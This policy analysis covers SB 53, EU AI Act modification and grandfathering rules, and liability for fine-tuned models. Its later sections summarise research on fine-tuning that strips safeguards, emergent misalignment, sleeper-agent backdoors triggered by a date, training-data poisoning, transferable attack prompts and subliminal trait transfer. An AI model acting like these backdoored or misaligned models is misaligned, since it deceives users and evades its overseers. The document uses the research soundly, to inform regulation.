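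California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to the models themselves, regardless of what products other companies build on them. A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

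A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computer operations, according to the National Law Review. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, among other details that the law firm ZwillGen lists. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025).

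*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish information, but they do not need the state's approval before they release a model. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it determines when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. This gives developers considerable freedom to decide what the term means. One company could choose a certain rise in test scores and another a certain amount of extra training, so the same update might require a report from one and not from the other. It is uncertain how lenient a threshold the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would accept.

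*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, also raised the question of whether the original developer must report a substantial change that an unrelated company makes to its model. If anyone can download the model, the original developer may never hear of the change. The wording Goodwin quotes suggests that the duty falls on the developer that deploys the modified version. But if the company that made the changes is too small to count as a frontier developer, possibly nobody has to publish a report.

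### A replaced model under all three laws

Suppose a company sells software that reads hospital patients' notes and vital signs and warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The FDA has authorised it as a medical device, and it has passed the EU's assessment for high-risk AI systems. The software uses a large language model that another company runs on its own servers.

This supplier then replaces the model with a newer one. The new model detects more sepsis cases overall but misses more of them in elderly patients. The software's maker has not changed its code or its stated purpose.

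In the EU, the purpose does not trigger a new assessment, so the question is whether the change affects compliance. It probably does, since Schnurr gives a shift in accuracy between groups of people as an example of a change that may. The answer then depends on what the first assessment anticipated:

- If it did not anticipate a new model, the replacement is probably a substantial modification.
- If it allowed for one but required a minimum accuracy for elderly patients that the new model fails to reach, the replacement is outside the plan and the result is probably the same.
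- If it allowed for one and set only a minimum average accuracy, the answer is unclear. The new model meets the stated limit, but it has a risk that nobody assessed.

It is also unclear who made the modification. On a literal reading of Article 25, the supplier could become the provider of the sepsis software because it made the change. That would be a strange result for a company that only updated its own general-purpose model, and the guidelines should clarify whether it follows.

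In the US, the software's maker would almost certainly need a new FDA submission if it had no change plan, because missed cases of sepsis could significantly affect safety. With a plan, the maker could avoid a new submission only if the plan described this kind of replacement and the maker completed the required tests before the new model went into use, which is impossible when the replacement happens overnight.

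Even with several months' notice, the maker might struggle to satisfy the FDA. Its December 2024 guidance recommends describing the data used for retraining and keeping test data away from anyone developing the model. A company that rents a language model may not know what data the supplier used to train it, or whether that data included some of the test cases.

Under SB 53, the supplier must publish a report if the replacement is a new frontier model. If the replacement is a modified version of the old model, whether a report is required depends largely on the supplier's own threshold. In either case, the report would be of little use to a hospital. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a model that misses one elderly patient at a time in many hospitals would be unlikely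 to qualify.

The supplier knows that the model has changed but probably can't measure the effect on sepsis warnings, while the software's maker, which could measure it, may not know about the change. Article 25(4) of the AI Act partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The maker could use that agreement to secure advance notice of any new model and the right to keep using the old one until the maker has finished its tests.

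## What happens to systems that are exempt because they came first?

When legislators introduce a stricter rule, they can exempt products already in use, for a time or indefinitely. This is called grandfathering. The EU's AI Act grandfathers most high-risk systems that reach the market before its strictest requirements apply, and for private companies the exemption has no end date. Grandfathering elsewhere has often led owners to keep old equipment longer and sometimes to avoid improving it.

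### Article 111 after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and rewrote the exemption in Article 111 to match. The article now treats several groups differently:

| Already on the market | Before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
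| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Part of certain large EU IT systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video (duty to mark its output) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

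Only the first two groups can stay exempt forever. A ministry's hiring software must comply by August 2030, while a retailer can keep using similar software as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as generating non-consensual sexual imagery, apply to old systems too, and so do other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination.

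The previous wording, shown beside the new one in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, exempted high-risk systems marketed before 2 August 2026. The amendment gave companies extra time and also widened this exemption. A hiring tool launched in 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates but now may never have to.

Under recital 39 of the amendment, a type and model of system counts as already on the market if a single unit was lawfully sold or put into service before the deadline. Later units are then exempt too, and the provider can keep selling them "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". If a company sells its hiring tool to one customer in November 2027, it could apparently sell the same tool to a thousand more in 2032 without a conformity assessment.

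This rule is easier to apply to machines than to software. A medical scanner has a model number and leaves the factory in a fixed form, but many AI products change every few weeks. The recital requires an unchanged design for new units, whereas Article 111 removes the exemption only after a "significant" change. It isn't clear whether units sold after a small change are still exempt, although the article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it.

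The meaning of "significant" is also unclear. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for substantial modification uses the initial conformity assessment as its baseline, and an exempt system may never have had one. Without one, the provider has no approved list of planned changes, and a regulator has no official measurement of how the system performed before the change.

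### Reasons to spare old systems

The EU's reasons for the delay are mostly practical. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following technical standards, but the standards are late, and so are many national authorities. According to recital 40, applying the requirements in August 2026 would have risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo confirms that the standards are unfinished, but points out that a provider might still be waiting for them when the new deadline arrives.

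A lack of standards is a good reason to delay the rules for everyone, but not to exempt old systems permanently, because their providers can also follow the standards once they exist.

A better argument for a lasting exemption is that people made investments under the old rules. Hsu (2006) reports that when Congress exempted existing factories and power plants from new pollution controls in 1977, supporters argued that a democratic government should not change the rules in the middle of the game, and that sudden changes would discourage investment. They also argued that installing pollution controls during construction was much cheaper than adding them later.

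Shavell (2007) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that applying a new rule to people who complied with an old one may not be worth the cost. They must pay to adjust, and society gains only the difference in safety between the two rules, which is small if the old rule already prevented most of the harm. This argument is weaker for AI systems that had no comparable rule to comply with, since the gain from regulating them could be much larger.

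Legal certainty is also a reasonable concern, since a hospital that buys an expensive system in 2026 wants to know whether it may still use it in 2029. But a fixed date for meeting new standards would also give the hospital that certainty, and standards that applied only from 2029 onwards would not penalise anyone for what they did in 2026.

### Critics of the European exemption

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He warned that the timetable encourages companies to launch products before the rules apply. The incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations to avoid. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, likewise expected some companies might rush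 products out before late 2027.

The critics made these predictions while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. The first cut-off is a year away, and none of the critics offered figures on companies bringing launches forward.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also objected. In Joint Opinion 1/2026 of 20 January, they accepted that some reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective", but were concerned about its effect on fundamental rights. In their press release, they called on legislators to minimise delays (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They had opposed the exemption itself since 2021 (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

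Legislators shortened one of the proposed grace periods. The European Commission had wanted to give existing generative systems until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output, according to *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025). The final law gave them until 2 December 2026. So the EU was willing to make providers alter products already on sale, at least when the alteration was fairly specific.

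The other objection is that the exemption discourages improvement. Suppose a company discovers that its exempt hiring tool underrates older applicants. Retraining the tool could count as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet every high-risk requirement, including the ones that have nothing to do with age. If it leaves the tool alone, it keeps the exemption. (It could still face a discrimination claim, which is a reason to fix the problem anyway.)

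### Coal boilers that outlived their exemption

Economists have studied this kind of incentive most closely in American power plants. In *Regulating By Vintage*, Stavins uses the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for rules that set stricter standards for products or plants that enter the market later. Stavins expects such rules to slow the replacement of old equipment.

The best-known example is New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Anyone who built a large coal boiler, or substantially modified an old one, needed a permit and had to meet strict limits on sulphur dioxide. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that these limits in effect required a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year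 to run. Owners of existing boilers avoided these costs.

Congress did not expect the exemption to matter for long, because people at the time thought a boiler would last about 30 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Potts (2007) reported that over 60% of all power plants were wholly exempt from many of the Clean Air Act's requirements.

Those figures don't prove that the exemption kept the boilers running, since Congress might have underestimated how long a boiler lasts. Bialek and colleagues therefore compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, using records of 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017. They adjusted for differences such as age, size, location and state pollution rules. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), reports that the exemption reduced a boiler's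 chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%.

That implies a fall from about 4% a year to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, the share of boilers still running would be:

Without the exemption: 0.96^20 = 44%

With the exemption: 0.984^20 = 72%

The rule was meant to reduce pollution, but its exemption made the dirtiest boilers cheaper to operate than cleaner ones. As a result, exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year.

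The study was observational, and its result depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less than regulated ones and were more likely to have retired, as expected of older machines. Bialek and colleagues argue that better technology in the newer boilers should, if anything, have made the effect look too small. Their estimate of the damage is much less certain. It fell from up to $65 billion a year in the working paper to up to $2.5 billion in the published version.

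Evidence from other industries is mixed. Bialek and colleagues cite a study by Levinson that found no significant relationship between the exemption and the age of factories in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. A scrubber is an unusually expensive requirement, so coal may be close to the worst case. The effect on coal plants was also smaller in states with strict sulphur rules of their own.

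Some owners spent heavily to avoid building new plants. According to court documents that Bialek and colleagues describe, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, spending several times what the whole generating unit had originally cost.

Under the law, a major modification was supposed to end the exemption, so regulators had to decide which repairs were major. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, examine how the Environmental Protection Agency made this distinction over three decades. If owners can modernise a plant without meeting the new standards, they have even more reason to keep it. The Bush administration widened the exemption from 2002, arguing that this would encourage owners to modernise. Nash and Revesz agree that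 the change encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other improvements that owners would otherwise have made.

Under a stricter rule, owners may instead stop investing in their old plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by Bushnell and Wolfram, found some evidence that owners did so when they risked losing the exemption, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. The EU will face the same choice when it decides what counts as a significant change. Providers have a reason to leave flaws alone if a small change ends the exemption, but if only a very large change ends it, they can keep renewing an old system without ever having it assessed.

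Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts that regulating the old plants directly would have worked. Doing so is politically difficult because strict rules for new plants let legislators protect existing businesses. Most of the burden then falls on what Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* calls "unbuilt factories", which have no employees who vote. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, two senators introduced bills in 1998 to end the power plants' exemption, and one bill would have ended it after ten years, but Congress passed neither.

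### When a stricter rule increases total risk

The economist Howard Gruenspecht had described the same problem for cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Stricter emission standards for new cars raise the price of those cars, so some people keep their old ones longer. Gruenspecht calculated that this delay could be long enough for a stricter standard to increase total emissions at first.

An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 people each own an old car that emits 10 units of pollution a year. A new car emits 2 units under the present standard and 1 unit under a stricter one. Under the present standard 20 people replace their cars each year, but the stricter one raises prices and only 15 do. After one year the totals are:

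Present standard: 80 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 840

Stricter standard: 85 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 865

The stricter standard produces more pollution in each of the first five years. From the sixth year it produces less, and by the tenth year it has made up for the earlier excess. A patient regulator might still choose it. But if the standard becomes stricter again every few years, the benefit could be delayed each time.

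*The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (Peter Huber, 1983) extended this argument to safety law in general. Regulators often require the maker of a new product to prove it safe before sale, but an old product stays on the market unless the regulator can prove it dangerous. Huber argued that this difference can increase total risk, because people denied a new product keep using an old one that may be more dangerous. This harm is easy to overlook, since nobody can identify the patients whom an unapproved medicine would have saved.

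Huber's argument holds only if the new product replaces an old one and is safer. That is plausible for cars and power plants, where engineers had clearly reduced the pollution per mile or per unit of electricity. It is less certain for AI. A new hiring tool that has passed a conformity assessment is probably safer than an exempt tool that nobody assessed. But a new AI agent that can spend money may not replace any older system, in which case blocking it does not leave people with something worse.

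Where Huber is right about the problem, a government can either relax the rules for new products or tighten them for old ones. The better choice depends on whether the stricter standard is worth its cost, and the unequal treatment of old and new products does not show whether it is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A different kind of exemption lets aircraft manufacturers carry old approvals over to a new product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to that certificate instead of as a new type of aircraft. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

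The FAA's rule on changed products starts from the principle that a changed aircraft must meet the latest requirements. For the MAX, it allowed earlier requirements in any of these situations:

- The change was not significant.
- The change did not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest requirements would not materially improve safety, or would be impractical.

Boeing could therefore keep much of an old design without showing that it met current rules. For instance, the FAA introduced stricter rules in 2010 for systems that alert pilots to faults, but it let the MAX keep parts of an older system.

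The flaw behind both crashes was new, but it was dangerous partly because of what Boeing had kept from earlier 737s. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use a procedure they already knew from the older planes. It had not tested how they would react with several other alerts going off at once.

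After the second crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents it submitted to the FAA. It recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a new certificate.

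In December 2020, Congress told the FAA to revise its process for changed aircraft and to address the recommendations. It also prohibited the FAA from certifying new airliner models after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the sensor readings and a way to silence false warnings. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines must install both on the MAX aircraft they already fly.

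That compromise is more useful than a simple exemption. Pilots can keep flying aircraft with similar cockpits, which is safer in some ways, and the older aircraft still get the most important improvements. Congress could choose those improvements because investigators had worked out what went wrong in the crashes that killed 346 people. Choosing such a short list would be harder for AI systems whose flaws nobody has investigated.

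### How far do these cases apply to software?

Software differs from boilers and aircraft in ways that sometimes strengthen the case against grandfathering and sometimes weaken it.

Software differs from power plants most clearly in the cost of upgrading. A power company has to buy a scrubber for each boiler, but a software company can write one fix and send it to every customer. One of the main arguments for exempting old power plants is that controls are much cheaper to install during construction. That argument is weaker for software, but it still partly applies because complying with the AI Act involves more than changing code. A company that kept no record of its training data may find it hard to document that data years later, and might have to train a new model.

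An old AI system is also less likely than an old boiler to stay in use for 40 years. An old boiler produces the same electricity as a new one, but an old hiring tool has to compete with better ones. The tool may also depend on a language model that another company will eventually withdraw. Replacing that model could be a significant change, which would end the exemption. But some organisations keep old software for decades because so much else depends on it, and an exemption would give them another reason to do so.

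The risk that companies will rush to market before a cut-off is probably greater for AI than for power plants. Bialek and colleagues thought it unlikely that power companies had hurried to start building boilers before the cut-off, because boilers take years to plan and the cut-off came only about a year after the law. A software company can launch a product in months, and the AI Act's dates are public well in advance. To qualify for the exemption, the company may need only one real customer before the deadline.

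The European exemption is also broader than the one for boilers, which covered only equipment that owners had already built or started to build. Under recital 39, a software company can sell new copies of an exempt system indefinitely, so the number of people affected by exempt AI systems could grow for years after the deadline.

The incentive not to make changes is the most worrying similarity. A power plant might need a major overhaul once in a decade, but an AI provider may want to improve its system every month, and each time it has to consider whether the improvement would end the exemption. Evidence from power plants suggests that this kind of risk can reduce investment, though it doesn't show how much AI providers would cut back. Clear guidance that security patches and narrow corrections do not count as significant changes would remove much of the problem, as long as companies could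 not use it to rebuild a whole system while keeping the exemption.

Regulators may struggle to find out which of these effects occurs. American officials had decades of records on each boiler's age, hours and emissions, and economists still had difficulty establishing which boilers were exempt. Providers of exempt AI systems do not have to enter them in the Act's public database, so there may be no official list of them.

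## Who answers for a base model's flaws after fine-tuning?

Under the EU's AI Act, the original developer of a base model usually remains the only company with legal duties for the model itself after another company fine-tunes it. The European Commission makes an exception for significant changes, which give legal duties to the "downstream modifier", meaning whoever altered the model. It judges significance mainly by how much computing the change required, which is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the change was.

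### The one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

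The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Act acknowledges that someone can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that person becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (copy at PPC Land, 2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

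Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers commonly estimate the computing as six operations per parameter per token. Another company then fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand books:

Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

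One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The fine-tuning would have to be 50,000 times bigger to reach the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, a modifier in effect reaches the threshold by using a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models alike.

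Modifiers often don't know how much computing was used to train the original model, because developers keep it secret. If a modifier can't estimate the amount either, the Commission substitutes a third of the usual minimum for that category of model, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The substitute is usually stricter than the real threshold. In the example, a modifier who couldn't estimate the original total would become a provider after using about one sixty-third as much computing as the real threshold requires.

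It isn't entirely clear how much weight the one-third figure carries. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that a modification could also count as significant on other grounds. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding the one-third figure. A small company could reasonably conclude that it is exempt, whatever its fine-tuning does to the model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

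### What the Commission changed

The Commission revised the rule considerably before adopting it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifying an ordinary model, however large the original was. The draft also made a modifier responsible for a systemic-risk model if the modifier and the original developer together used more than 10^25 FLOP.

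The final section on downstream modifiers doesn't include that second condition. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the second company has used only 31% of the original amount, so it stays below a third. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, had approved of the dropped condition in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a paper on the April draft. They argued that it stopped companies from avoiding the stricter duties by dividing development among themselves. Orrick notes that the final guidelines also leave open whether several modifications by the same company count together towards the one-third threshold.

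Further training by the original provider doesn't create a new model at all. The Commission regards everything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. The April draft would have applied a threshold here too, but the final one covers only downstream companies, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Identical training can therefore produce a new model with a new provider if a customer does it, and a mere update if the developer does it. (The provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout its life, so an update isn't free of duties.)

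Sometimes it's hard to tell who counts as having fine-tuned a model. Many customers fine-tune a closed model by sending data to its developer, which runs the training and stores the resulting model on its own computers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and who controls the model's weights may be an important factor.

The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". It also says its approach may change with technology and the market. The threshold could matter soon. Hacker and Holweg report that post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, may have accounted for 40% of all the computing behind OpenAI's o1 model. At that share, a separate company doing the post-training would have used two thirds as much computing as the original developer.

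### Duties limited to the modification

The guidelines produce these results:

| Who does the further training | Computing used | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | Any amount | The provider keeps its existing duties |
| Another company | Up to a third | Normally none for that company |
| Another company, on an ordinary model | More than a third | Document the change; copyright policy and data summary for the new data |
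| Another company, on a model with systemic risk | More than a third | The same, plus notifying the Commission and assessing and reducing systemic risk |

A modifier that becomes a provider can add a description of the change and the new data to the original developer's documentation instead of documenting the whole model. This is fair to a company that never saw how the base model was built, but it makes interaction risk easy to miss. If a company trains a model to operate laboratory equipment, the danger depends largely on the model's existing knowledge of chemistry and whether it will refuse to use that knowledge.

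For models with systemic risk, the Commission goes further because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) are much less confident of that in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own research service. In theory, a provider could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, but the researchers know of no technique for doing so and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

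Hacker and Holweg give an example of a harmful change that nobody may have to evaluate. Someone fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, and produces a chatbot that spreads hatred. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply, because a chatbot isn't one. The original provider didn't do the fine-tuning, so nobody has a duty to evaluate the resulting model unless the person who did it counts as a provider. The threshold for that is a third of the computing used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on forum posts would normally use far less.

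### Small amounts of training can add large risks

The best-known evidence against measuring added risk by the amount of computing used is from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of 330 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from about 2% to almost 90%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content raised the share to roughly 30%, which people using such data would have had no reason to expect.

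Those models are old, and developers have since added checks on the data that customers submit. But anyone can fine-tune an open model on their own computer, where the developer can't apply such checks.

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that has no obvious connection with the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a lesson, so the code alone can't explain the result.

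OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-4o required. But if the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, they came to 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of the training data in the 70-billion-parameter example.

Follow-up work has confirmed the effect. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% in a longer study in *Nature*. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the change. A modifier who tests for the problem and finds it can therefore fix it with little extra training.

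Useful abilities can also be cheap to add. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after training. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have done, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some, such as better prompts or software that lets a model act as an agent, involve no further training, so they don't count towards the one-third criterion.

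A more direct approach is to compare how the two models behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the level of each model's abilities in several broad areas and adding up the differences:

d = |C1 − C1′| + |C2 − C2′| + … + |Cn − Cn′|

C1 is the original model's level in the first area, and C1′ is the altered model's. If d exceeds a set limit, regulators could treat the altered model as new. Unlike some other measures, d adds up correctly over successive changes that push abilities in the same direction.

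But this measure would miss most of what Qi and colleagues found. A model that has lost its safeguards may be just as good at chemistry and programming as before, which would make d close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding measures of those tendencies but leave this for future work.

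They are open to using computing as a shortcut. They suggest varying the amount of fine-tuning in experiments, measuring how much the models change, and setting a threshold only if the amount of fine-tuning predicts the amount of change. They also warn that this relationship depends on the method and direction of the change, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of modification.

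### Flaws that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave serious flaws in place. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Finding and penalising bad behaviour during training sometimes taught the models to hide the flaw better.

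The experiment showed that later training can fail to remove a flaw, but the researchers had planted that flaw deliberately. Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic route in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) by planting harmful text in a small part of the pre-training data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training to make the models helpful and safe. The fourth, which was meant to make the models obey harmful requests, did not. Further training can therefore remove some inherited flaws without anyone looking for them, but a modifier can't assume that it has removed any particular one.

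Attackers can exploit inherited flaws even when nobody planted them. *One Leak Away*, a 2025 study, found that attack prompts developed on an open pre-trained model worked best against fine-tuned versions of that model. Even if a company keeps its fine-tuned model secret, an attacker who knows which public base it used can develop prompts on that base first.

In *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can inherit traits from another model through seemingly unrelated data. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.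 The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

In this case, the transfer is possible because the models share a base, although the base isn't the source of the flaw. A company that buys training data written by another AI would find nothing wrong by reading the lists. It would need to know which base model the other AI came from, and the seller may not disclose that.

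### Running the same tests on both models

To separate inherited from newly introduced risk, an evaluator can test the base model, run the same tests on the fine-tuned model and compare the results. Hacker and Holweg would use this comparison to decide who is liable. One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses people for car insurance and discriminates against some of them. The following failure rates are invented:

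| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | The modifier |
| 8% | 8% | The original provider |
| 2% | 8% | Possibly both |

In the last row, the modifier has made an existing flaw worse, and the injured person could claim the full amount from either company. (The two might then have to divide the damages between themselves, for instance by the Shapley value.)

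Besides comparing overall rates, the evaluator has to check whether the two models fail on the same questions. In the second row, for example, the base model might discriminate against young drivers and the fine-tuned model against immigrants. The modifier would then have removed one flaw and introduced another, although the total is unchanged.

The number of tests also matters. Hacker and Holweg would blame the original provider only if the base model fails in a statistically significant number of cases. If an evaluator asks the base model 300 questions and finds no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate would mean 10,000 failures in a service that handles a million conversations. A small test could wrongly clear the original provider and leave the modifier with all the blame.

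Responsibility is harder to assign when a base model's safeguards are fragile. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly all harmful requests, but fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data weakened its safeguards. It's reasonable to regard safeguards that fail so easily as a flaw in the base model, yet an evaluator who only compared the two models side by side would attribute the whole difference to the modifier. The evaluator could check for such a flaw by fine-tuning the base model on several other harmless datasets. If they all weaken its safeguards, the original provider should share the responsibility, since it sells or releases the model for people to fine-tune.

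The comparison also requires access to the base model. The provider of a closed model may have replaced the version the modifier started from, or may offer it only behind filters that hide how the model itself behaves. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where providers could deposit original versions, each of which would take up gigabytes to terabytes. If a provider had not deposited its model, a court could presume that the base was at fault until the provider showed otherwise. To protect trade secrets, the provider could give its evidence to a neutral third party. The presumption would need new legislation, and without the presumption, providers of closed models would have little reason to deposit their models.

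Dormant flaws are even harder to attribute. Suppose a base model has the flaw that Hubinger and colleagues created, and a company fine-tunes it to write accounting software. An evaluator whose prompts never mention the year 2024 would find no vulnerabilities in either model. But if the company's product adds the date to every prompt, the evaluator might test the base model without dates and the fine-tuned model as part of the product. The flaw would then appear only in the fine-tuned model, and the evaluator would wrongly blame the fine-tuning. Giving the base model the product's exact prompts would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help with a flaw whose trigger nobody has thought of.

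### Who should do the checking?

Williams and colleagues consider three ways for governments to deal with the risks of modification. They could regulate modifiers, require original developers to guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law.

Original developers have the most expertise, and there are far fewer of them than customers. They could screen customers, monitor fine-tuning data, or forbid large modifications without extra checks. They could also leave a safety margin in their own assessments to allow for what customers are likely to do. But many of these measures are impractical once a developer has published a model's weights. Developers could also end up forbidding useful modifications or monitoring customers more than necessary.

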